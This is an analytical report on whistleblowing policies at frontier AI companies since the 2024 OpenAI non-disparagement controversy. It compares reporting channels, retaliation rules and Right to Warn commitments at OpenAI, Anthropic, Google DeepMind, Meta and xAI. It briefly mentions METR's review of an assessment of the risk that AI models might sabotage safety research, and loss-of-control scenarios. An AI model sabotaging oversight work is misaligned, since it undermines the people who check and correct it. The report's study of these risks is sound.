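# Whistleblowing policies at frontier AI companies since the 2024 OpenAI departures

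## The 2024 OpenAI departures and what the Right to Warn letter asked for

A whistleblowing policy is a company's written rules on how staff may report wrongdoing or danger, who investigates, and how the company protects those who report. These rules became a public issue in May 2024 at frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. That month, journalists obtained exit documents in which OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the Right to Warn letter, which asked all advanced AI companies to make four commitments on what employees may say and to whom.

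People often confuse confidentiality agreements with non-disparagement agreements. A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement, which employees often sign when they leave, forbids criticising the company, even based on public facts. Retaliation is any harm done to an employee because of a report, from exclusion from meetings to dismissal.

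### The exit papers

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests on a schedule, and employees tend to think of vested equity as theirs. On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose all of their vested equity if they declined to sign an exit agreement, or if they signed it and then broke its terms. Piper wrote that the agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

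Documents that Vox published soon afterwards filled in the mechanics. Leavers had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their units, and in two cases OpenAI gave them seven days to sign. One man who turned down the first agreement and sought legal advice then got a different warning: OpenAI would shut him out of future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn shares into cash. (The more usual bargain, as a commenter noted in a forum thread started by simeon_c, is some extra severance pay in return for a signature. OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned.)

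*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the key clauses of the non-disparagement agreement. A signer who breached it became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no cap. The post estimates that over 500 people may have signed, but this is a guess from an incomplete list of former staff, and several people on early versions of the list turned out never to have signed. One signer wrote in the comments that, based on legal advice, the agreement was probably unenforceable, but thought that signing had still had some effect because people want a reputation for keeping their agreements.

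Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 and quit in April 2024, telling his team he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was prepared to forfeit all his vested equity, which he told the New York Times was worth roughly $1.7 million. In a thread that simeon_c started, he put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

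OpenAI backed down before it became clear whether it would carry out the threat. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, said the company had never clawed back vested equity, and said he had not known about the provision. Vox found his signature on the incorporation documents that gave the company this power. On May 23, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and released former staff from the promise, except where OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

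The release was less complete than it sounds. Former employees who compared notes under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had received differently worded emails. One realised that the email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and so had to ask HR for permission to say anything about the release. The signer who doubted that the agreement was enforceable argued that any criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company breaches the confidentiality agreement anyway, so the non-disparagement clause only adds a restriction on criticism based on public information. This seems right, and if so, the confidentiality agreement OpenAI kept was more effective at preventing criticism than the non-disparagement clause it gave up, though the clause was more embarrassing.

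### The letter

In the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) object that "broad confidentiality agreements" let employees voice concerns only to the companies that may be failing to address them. They add that ordinary whistleblower protections don't help much, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. A researcher who thinks a company is rushing out a dangerous model may have no illegal conduct to report.

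The letter addressed its demands to the whole industry, but 11 of its 13 signers came from OpenAI. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name, and four current and two former employees signed anonymously. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, then working there and previously at Anthropic. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

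The letter first asks companies not to make or enforce any agreement that bars criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording is broad enough to cover both of OpenAI's threats, cancelling equity and blocking its sale. The commitment applies only to criticism about risk, so a company could accept it and still forbid former employees to complain about their old managers.

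Under the letter's second principle, a company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators, and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. An anonymous hotline that reports only to the company's legal department would not meet this principle.

The third asks for a culture of open criticism. Current and former employees could raise risk-related concerns with any of those three audiences or with the public without trying internal channels first, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.

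The fourth commitment goes furthest. A company would not retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related *confidential* information after other processes have failed. The signers accept that people should release no more than necessary, and that employees should first use the anonymous process described in the second commitment once an adequate one exists. Until then, the signers say, employees should remain free to go to the public.

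A company can also resist this request in good conscience more easily than the other three. The signers don't say who decides that a process has failed, and AI companies do hold secrets that outsiders could misuse. Even one commenter on the LessWrong post who was angry about the exit papers supported contracts that stop knowledge about AI capabilities from spreading, while opposing contracts that stop criticism.

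OpenAI did not commit to any of the letter's requests in its reply. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline.

### The complaint to the SEC

The next challenge sought to enforce existing law, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. On July 1, 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about a formal complaint they had filed with the agency. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), which first reported this, described employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements that could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators.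 Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) gave two of the alleged terms: employees needed consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and they could not accept whistleblower payments from the government. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the earlier agreements immediately and review OpenAI's efforts to comply.

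ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. Senator Charles Grassley, who had obtained a copy of the letter, wrote to Altman on August 1. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and how many requests it had received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. Such requests would suggest that employees thought they needed permission.

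The nearest thing to an answer in writing is a policy dated October 2024.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

In the three-page first version of its whistleblowing policy, OpenAI (2024) promised not to prohibit anyone from reporting to, or sharing documents with, the SEC or any other agency that enforces laws or regulations, a commitment the whistleblowers had pressed for. Staff could raise concerns with their manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline. OpenAI barred personnel from trying to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously. The policy protected people who reported in good faith, even if their concern later proved unfounded.

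OpenAI's 2024 policy offered little on AI safety. It covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies on safe development. Anyone worried about a research or launch decision was referred to the team responsible for that subject, which may well have been the team that made the decision. The policy set no deadlines for OpenAI.

OpenAI revised its policy on January 12, 2026, after the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, had sent it an evaluation of the older text. OpenAI told AIWI that a revision was already under way. The biggest change is a separate category of "AI Safety Concerns", which OpenAI (2026) defines as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The examples include gaps in testing before a launch, weak safeguards against known misuse, and noncompliance with the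 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for handling severe risks from its models. This is a real gain for signers of the June 2024 letter, because the policy now covers conduct that is dangerous but legal.

OpenAI follows up on the two kinds of report very differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within 2 business days, assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and promises an update within 30 days unless extenuating circumstances prevent it. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

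None of those deadlines applies to AI safety concerns, which OpenAI prefers staff to raise in ordinary working discussions. Staff can also go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. Compliance then consults subject experts and may decide that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or may escalate it to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends but sets no deadline.

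OpenAI also now defines retaliation, which it had left undefined in 2024. The definition covers any adverse action taken because someone used the policy, or meant to discourage people from raising concerns, including subtle forms such as "intentionally isolating you". It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is reasonable, but an employer would probably describe a contested dismissal the same way. The 2026 text no longer includes the explicit ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters, though OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would reveal them.

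OpenAI's policy lets staff report to any government body authorised to take reports, including Congress, without telling the company first. It directs them to the California Attorney General's hotline for breaches of SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which protects some AI company whistleblowers. The policy does not list journalists or independent safety organisations as permitted recipients, and it gives unauthorised disclosure to third parties as an example of misconduct. In announcing the revision, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company fired three researchers in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information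 with an outside AI safety group. In the European Union, according to an appendix to the policy, going public may be legally protected in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

The January text was still current in July 2026, and no later revision has surfaced. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company brought in four outside groups in November to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under protocols that cover discussions with employees. This gives the groups some contact with staff, but their stated purpose is evaluation rather than taking reports.

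OpenAI is a useful point of comparison partly because little else was public. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, OpenAI could link to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic reported non-public ones.

### A checklist for the other companies

1. **Non-disparagement.** Has the company given up agreements that bar criticism over risk, for people who have already left as well, and put vested equity beyond its own reach? OpenAI mostly has, through its May 2024 promises. The 2026 policy doesn't mention the subject.
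2. **Anonymous channel.** Can current and former staff reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body without giving their names, and can they verify that? OpenAI has an anonymous line to its own Compliance team, which decides what goes to the board. Staff may go to regulators directly. There is no independent body, and outside the EU the policy does not expressly cover former employees.
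3. **Open criticism.** May staff voice risk concerns in public if they keep trade secrets out of it? OpenAI encourages debate inside the company and grants no general right to speak outside it.
4. **Public disclosure as a last resort.** If the other channels fail, will the company refrain from retaliating against someone who makes confidential risk information public? OpenAI makes no such promise, and acknowledges possible protection only in the limited cases that EU law defines.

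## Anthropic: from non-disparagement clauses to a published reporting policy

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, also had non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish replied to a critic in a public forum thread that the company had included the clauses by default, and had also put them in some employment contracts outside the US. Anthropic had begun removing them on June 1, nine days after OpenAI released its former staff from theirs. McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed a clause was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce one against someone who raised safety concerns.

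He also wrote that Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested equity. This differs from OpenAI's practice, since someone who refused to sign at Anthropic would typically lose a few weeks' or months' severance pay, which companies mostly offer only to people they dismiss or lay off. The clauses were also ordinary. One commenter, a startup founder, had two template severance letters from an investor and a law firm, and both contained a non-disparagement clause and a clause keeping the terms secret.

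McCandlish had expressed regret that some non-disparagement agreements were unclear about whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that their own agreement had clearly forbidden it. Anthropic then said it did not deny having offered confidential non-disparagement agreements. It later released that person from the entire agreement, not just for safety concerns, but didn't say whether it would do the same for others. Anthropic tied much less money to its clauses than OpenAI did, but it hid them in the same way and disclosed them only after outsiders had started asking.

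In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment on non-disparagement to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the published policy on how it tests and safeguards its models as they grow more capable. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises not to bind current staff, former staff or job applicants to terms that might deter them from publicly raising safety concerns. It may still offer agreements with a non-disparagement clause, provided the clause leaves signers free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

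### The reporting channel before publication

By then Anthropic already had an anonymous channel for staff to report possible noncompliance with its RSP, which an employee described in the same 2024 thread. An internal link led to a two-page policy, and from there to a reporting site run by an outside company. Anyone with the address could open the site from a private device, even after leaving Anthropic. The site accepted documents and issued a random password so that anonymous reporters could log back in and answer questions. Reports went by default to McCandlish, who was then the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the RSP.

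Someone who didn't trust the RSO could report to the board instead, through Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another commenter pointed out that someone with a complaint about the chief executive might want to contact a different board member. The employee thought such a complaint would get a fair hearing but agreed to suggest adding a second contact.

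Outsiders also wanted to read the policy. An employee replied that a published PDF reveals little about whether a company follows it, and that releasing internal documents takes up staff time and invites hostile misreadings. The first point is right. The second seems weak for a two-page document, which would probably have drawn only some unkind commentary. The critic who had been pressing for publication was partly persuaded, and suggested that an outside auditor could read the policy and publish a verdict. More than a year later, in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Anthropic still answered that its whistleblowing policy was not public.

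### The December 2025 policy

Anthropic published the policy in December 2025, shortly after Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that it was about to. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credited the company with being the second major AI developer to publish, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. (AIWI had itself been running a campaign for publication since July, with more than 35 signatories, so there had been some pressure.)

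The word "partial" in AIWI's title refers to the policy's scope, since staff may use it only to report suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles lawbreaking and other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published. The text addresses employees and board members, though AIWI thought research partners and outside evaluators could probably use the channel too.

Employees can report anonymously through a hotline run by NAVEX, an outside compliance company. Reports go to the RSO, by then another cofounder, Jared Kaplan, who decides whether to investigate. The board receives updates. Reports about the RSO's own conduct still go to the President, Daniela Amodei, so publishing the policy did not resolve the objection from 2024.

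The RSO is an awkward choice to take charge of noncompliance reports, because a serious report will often be a claim that one of the RSO's own decisions was wrong. Under the current RSP, the RSO approves decisions to develop and deploy models, makes the final decision with the chief executive on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and decides how to interpret the policy. The rule for reports about the RSO's conduct helps only if someone recognises that a complaint about a rushed release, for example, is also a complaint about the RSO who approved it.

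Anthropic promises not to retaliate, and describes raising an RSP concern internally as legally protected activity. AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant. Staff who think they have suffered retaliation report it to a manager or the People team (human resources). This is a weak point, since a manager is often the person retaliating. AIWI notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure partly reflects the fact that most whistleblowers start internally (75% of those in successful SEC cases in 2021), but it still suggests that people need protection at the internal stage.

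The policy also protects staff who report legal violations to the authorities. It gives no protection for going public.

### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic revised the reporting policy in February 2026, the same month its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. Employees can now report by email as well as through the hotline, and can choose which senior leader receives the report. A compliance team has joined the process. Employees can also ask informal questions about the RSP, and these questions do not count as reports.

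The corresponding commitments in the RSP are firmer than the December procedure. Anthropic promises that the choice of recipients will include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and a board member when the RSO's conduct is at issue. It also promises to investigate reports promptly and to document both the reports and the findings, whereas the December policy let the RSO decide whether to investigate. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not they were substantiated. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and "may" notify the public.

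Four more versions of the RSP followed between April and July 2026, and their changelogs list no change to noncompliance reporting. Version 3.4 does affect it indirectly, by changing who sees the unredacted Risk Reports, Anthropic's regular assessments of how dangerous its models are. Anthropic used to share these with all staff who hold regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives everyone else with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reason is that some of the material is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. That's fair, but it also means fewer people can notice if a published report leaves out something important.

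### A skipped safety test

Suppose an employee believes that Anthropic released a model without running a required safety test.

In December 2025 the case would have been fairly clear. The RSP then in force required a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. If a model had met either condition without being assessed, Anthropic would have broken its policy. The employee would report through NAVEX, and Kaplan would decide whether to investigate. If Kaplan had approved skipping the assessment, the employee could say so, and the report would go to Daniela Amodei instead. The board would hear about the report in an update.

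Since February 2026 the employee can send the same report by email, and to an executive outside the RSO's reporting line. Anthropic has to investigate, and the board will hear of the report within the quarter even if the investigation finds nothing. But the employee must make clear that the message is a report. A message asking whether the test was run might be taken for an informal question, and then none of these duties would apply. This could matter a good deal, because cautious people tend to phrase accusations as questions.

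The procedure has improved, but it is now harder to say which tests are required. In the current RSP, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It must describe in its Risk Reports the evaluations it ran, and put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. If a Risk Report described a test that never took place, the employee would have a strong case. If Anthropic decided against the test and openly said so, the employee would have to argue that the effort was not significant enough, under a policy that the RSO interprets.

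The noncompliance policy doesn't cover dangers that break no RSP commitment, such as a model that makes its users dependent on it, or a planned product that looks reckless in a way nobody foresaw when writing the RSP. On its Transparency Hub, which it updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists two other channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Anthropic describes only the RSP channel as anonymous. An employee worried about a danger outside the RSP could post in the forum and would probably be heard (the employee who described the hotline in 2024 said they would normally just raise a concern on the company's Slack). But no one would be obliged to investigate the concern or tell the board about it.

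OpenAI's policy is better on this point, at least on paper, because staff can report such a danger anonymously. However, the policy does not promise a formal investigation.

### Whether RSP 3.0 leaves less to report

A channel for reporting breaches of a policy is only as useful as the policy's commitments, and Anthropic rewrote those commitments in the same month. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original RSP committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. An employee who saw the company continue without those safeguards could have reported a breach of the policy's central commitment.

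That promise is now conditional. Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It describes the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic can therefore miss a goal without breaching the policy, but it must disclose the miss in its Risk Reports.

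The rewrite also created new duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and disclose where it has made redactions. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. A defender of version 3, replying to critics in a forum thread, gave examples of what would be a serious violation: skipping that approval, knowingly misleading readers of a Risk Report, redacting too much from the copy for external reviewers, or retaliating against someone who reported noncompliance. The same person denied that the rewrite was itself a violation, arguing that changing a policy is different from breaking it.

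That distinction is correct, but it is also the problem for a would-be whistleblower, because nearly everything on the defender's list concerns disclosure and procedure. Staff have gained several ways to report that Anthropic misdescribed a risk or skipped an approval, but version 3.0 mostly removed their ability to report that the company took a risk it had promised not to take, which is the most important thing for them to be able to report.

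The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic gave outside partners access to Claude Mythos Preview well before April 7, 2026, without publishing the analysis that the RSP required for a significantly more capable model. An employee could have reported this. In May, Anthropic revised its approach to these analyses, and the duty now applies when it deploys a model publicly, with a separate 30-day deadline for certain models in internal use. Whether or not the allegation was right, an employee would find it harder to make the same case about a similar release today.

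### How much staff use the channel

Anthropic has not published how many noncompliance reports it receives. The only figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage work such as the company's safety research, and asked whether there had been any whistleblowing related to the assessment. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations.

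That zero covers one subject and is hard to interpret, since there may have been nothing to report, or staff may have raised concerns on Slack or not trusted the hotline. AIWI would like companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous (a rough sign of how far staff trust the system), and how often reporters suffer retaliation. Anthropic committed in the December policy to monitoring how the system works through internal and external reviews, which AIWI called a first among frontier companies, but it has not committed to publishing the results. Since it now compiles a quarterly update for the board, publishing a count would take very little extra work.

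### Anthropic and the Right to Warn commitments

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on non-disparagement. Its promise is in a public policy, covers former employees, and lets people disclose any clause they have signed. The RSP doesn't mention vested equity, so the only source on that point is McCandlish's statement that the company never used it as leverage. The board can also amend the RSP, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish a change before the day it takes effect.

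The second commitment, an anonymous way to report to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, is about half met. An outside company runs the hotline, which is better than trusting the employer's own software. But reports go to executives, and the board normally sees them in quarterly updates. No independent body receives them. Staff can report legal violations to the authorities, but that is of limited use for an RSP breach that breaks no law.

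The third commitment covers freedom to raise risk concerns in public while protecting trade secrets. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses against such criticism. This falls short of a promise not to dismiss a current employee for it, and confidentiality agreements still apply. Anthropic offers none of the protection in the fourth commitment, which covers people who disclose confidential risk information after other channels have failed.

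### The September 2026 departures

Two researchers soon raised concerns publicly. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes his reason as irresponsible development of AI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested.

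Axios, which published the interview, called Coxon a whistleblower, but he wasn't reporting a breach, so the noncompliance channel was no use to him. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain why. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He writes that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's worst partly by luck.

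Mills mentions no contractual restriction on what Coxon could say, and Benton was criticising Anthropic by name within about two weeks of leaving. Both cases fit the company's promise on non-disparagement, but neither is a strong test of it. Coxon had no vested Anthropic equity to lose, and the two men were mostly giving opinions about the industry rather than disclosing what they had seen inside the company.

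Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Because Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, his reply may be better evidence about its culture than accounts from people who left.

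## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: company-wide codes and unpublished policies

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published much less of their whistleblowing rules than OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the three appears to have announced a change in response to the Right to Warn letter. But all three have internal whistleblowing policies that outsiders can't read, so any of them could have strengthened its policy since June 2024 without saying so.

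### Google DeepMind

The Google Code of Conduct applies to everyone at Google, including Google DeepMind's staff. Under Alphabet's *Code of Conduct*, employees of its subsidiaries follow their own employer's code if there is one. The latest known version of Google's code is dated January 17, 2024, almost five months before the letter.

Employees can raise a concern with their manager, HR, the Ethics & Business Integrity team or the Alphabet Helpline. The helpline is also open to contractors, vendors and interns. It accepts anonymous reports, but anonymous reporters have to check back in case investigators have questions. Staff can also write anonymously to the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board about misconduct by the chief executive, anyone who reports directly to the chief executive, or a senior vice president. This is a more direct route to the board than OpenAI offers, but it is limited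 to complaints about these executives and consists of a postal address.

Google prohibits retaliation against any worker who reports a possible violation of its code, company policy or the law, or who takes part in an investigation. It doesn't define retaliation in the code, and its only advice to staff who suffer it is to contact Ethics & Business Integrity. Open MIC's *Alphabet Whistleblower Resolution* (2021), a shareholder proposal, repeats the OECD's argument that a ban on retaliation is unlikely to encourage reporting without a system to enforce it, such as discipline for those who retaliate.

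The code doesn't mention AI, but Google's internal policies may be much better. In the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 survey, Google named the code as its public whistleblowing policy and said it also had "several internal policies". Its other answers go far beyond the code, so they presumably describe those internal policies. Google reported that staff can raise credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been broken, including concerns about loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down an AI system. It promised to acknowledge reports within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90, and to let whistleblowers go to regulators or other outside parties if it missed those deadlines. It also said that it explicitly bans excluding whistleblowers from meetings, blacklisting them and suing them, and that its whistleblowing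 team includes AI experts. If all this is accurate, Google's protections are among the strongest at any frontier company.

Google answered "Full" when the survey asked whether companies protect disclosures to outside parties such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI gave the same answer, but explained that its policy protects disclosures to agencies that enforce the law, which leaves out journalists. Google added no explanation, so its policy may protect no more than OpenAI's does.

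Google also answered that it has agreements with non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could limit public disclosure of AI risks, though not reports to regulators or inside the company. The question did not distinguish between the two kinds of clause. OpenAI gave the same answer but specified that it meant confidentiality clauses, plus mutual non-disparagement agreements in specific cases. Google did not say which kind it has, so it is unclear whether the company meets even the letter's first request.

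The Future of Life Institute did not accept the code as a whistleblowing policy and recorded Google DeepMind as having no public one. That seems right, because a researcher can learn from the code where to send a report, but not whether a dangerous model is a valid subject for one or how long an investigation should take. It is also unclear from the survey answers whether Google wrote its internal rules on AI before or after the letter.

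Google's past treatment of critics gives some reason to doubt its whistleblowing protections. The Future of Life Institute describes repeated conflicts between Google's management and staff who raised ethical or scientific objections, and several high-profile dismissals that the company often framed as security matters or academic disputes.

### Alex Turner and the Pentagon deal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, left Google DeepMind on June 9, 2026, after months of trying to stop Google from selling AI to the Pentagon without firm restrictions. The dispute went back to February 2025, when Google dropped its promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement and then told an interviewer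 that the company's principles had not changed. Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues expressed disappointment.

In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff reviewed it first, and the senior staff never got back to him. He also had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, hoping that Dean would threaten to resign. Google signed the Pentagon deal a few weeks after Turner sent his proposal. He learned of it from a Signal group chat, and he writes that Google never announced it internally. Transformer published his essay in July without a reply from Google.

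Turner does not allege retaliation, even though by his own account he criticised the company internally, lobbied its most senior people for months, and named them in public after leaving. This counts in Google's favour. But an open culture did not get him an answer, and the code gave him no right to one. The decision he objected to, as he describes it, broke no law and fitted the principles Google had rewritten the year before. He argues that it broke a 2018 public pledge, signed by Hassabis and Dean, never to support lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge was not a company rule, so the helpline probably would not have treated this as a violation. Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, a good-faith concern about harm to society at least gets a review and a notice when the review ends.

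Turner concludes that society can't rely on ethically motivated insiders to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation.

### Meta

Meta also relies on a general code, which it has reissued at least three times since the letter. Meta's *Code of Conduct* (2024) came out in December 2024, Meta's *Code of Conduct* (2025) followed a year later, and the current text dates from February 2026. The reporting rules have barely changed since Meta's *Build Responsibly* (2023), the September 2023 code that preceded the letter.

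In both the 2023 and 2026 versions of Meta's code, staff can raise concerns with a manager, the legal or compliance team, employee relations or internal audit. They can also use SpeakUp, Meta's integrity line, which accepts anonymous reports "in many cases". Meta promises not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who raises a good-faith concern about a possible violation of the law, the code or company policy. The promise also covers people who say they intend to raise a concern and those who help a colleague do so. Google's code does not include this extension. The changes since 2023 are small. Meta (2026) now lists retaliation alongside harassment and bullying as behaviour it doesn't tolerate, and expects managers to let people raise "ethical dilemmas". It has also dropped the word "ethically" from its instruction to act lawfully and honestly.

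None of this is specific to AI. Meta's passage on building AI responsibly is two sentences long and doesn't mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control, and the entry for SpeakUp lists no separate route for AI safety concerns. But Meta requires staff to help mitigate the risks of everything it builds and to raise concerns throughout product development, so an employee worried about a dangerous model could argue that colleagues had broken the code.

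Whether Meta's investigators would accept that argument probably depends on the company's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy. Meta cites this policy in its code, but the Future of Life Institute found that it isn't public. Meta has published its harassment policy in full, so it evidently doesn't object to publishing internal employment rules in general. It also didn't explain the whistleblower policy in the late-2025 survey. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies graded had responded, and Meta was the only American company that hadn't.

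Meta is much more explicit about leaks. It tells staff that sharing confidential information breaches their obligations even if they do it by accident or in good faith, and that its usual rule of assuming good intent doesn't apply. The ban includes sharing with colleagues who don't need the information for their jobs. Employees may still give a government agency documents about a possible legal violation without telling Meta.

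Meta also enforces at least one non-disparagement agreement, signed by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who later published an exposé. According to the Future of Life Institute, the British MP Louise Haigh said in 2025 that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order Meta had secured to stop her disparaging the company. Meta responds that she signed voluntarily. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that Meta strengthen its whistleblower protections, partly because of this enforcement. OpenAI, by contrast, released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Wynn-Williams worked on public policy rather than AI, but an AI researcher offered the same clause now has good reason to expect Meta to enforce it.

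### xAI

No public source shows what rules xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had before June 2024. In the late-2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked xAI why it keeps its whistleblowing policy private, but xAI gave no reason.

xAI's other survey answers describe a limited policy. Staff can use it to report violations of laws and regulations, but none of the other concerns on the survey's list, which included breaches of a company's own safety framework. They can report to a manager, the legal department, HR or a public authority, but not to the board. xAI accepts anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it sets no deadlines. xAI answered "None of the above" when asked which forms of retaliation the policy explicitly prohibits, from a list that included dismissal, demotion and legal action. A company can ban retaliation in general without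 listing its forms, as OpenAI pointed out in its own reply. However, xAI did say that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval.

The Future of Life Institute also quotes xAI as saying that its employees have "whistleblower protections" for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. xAI's current safety framework, which took effect on June 30, 2026, does not include this statement. The nearest thing is "employee escalation", which xAI (2026) lists as one of several ways it might learn of an incident, without saying whom the employee should contact or how the company would protect them.

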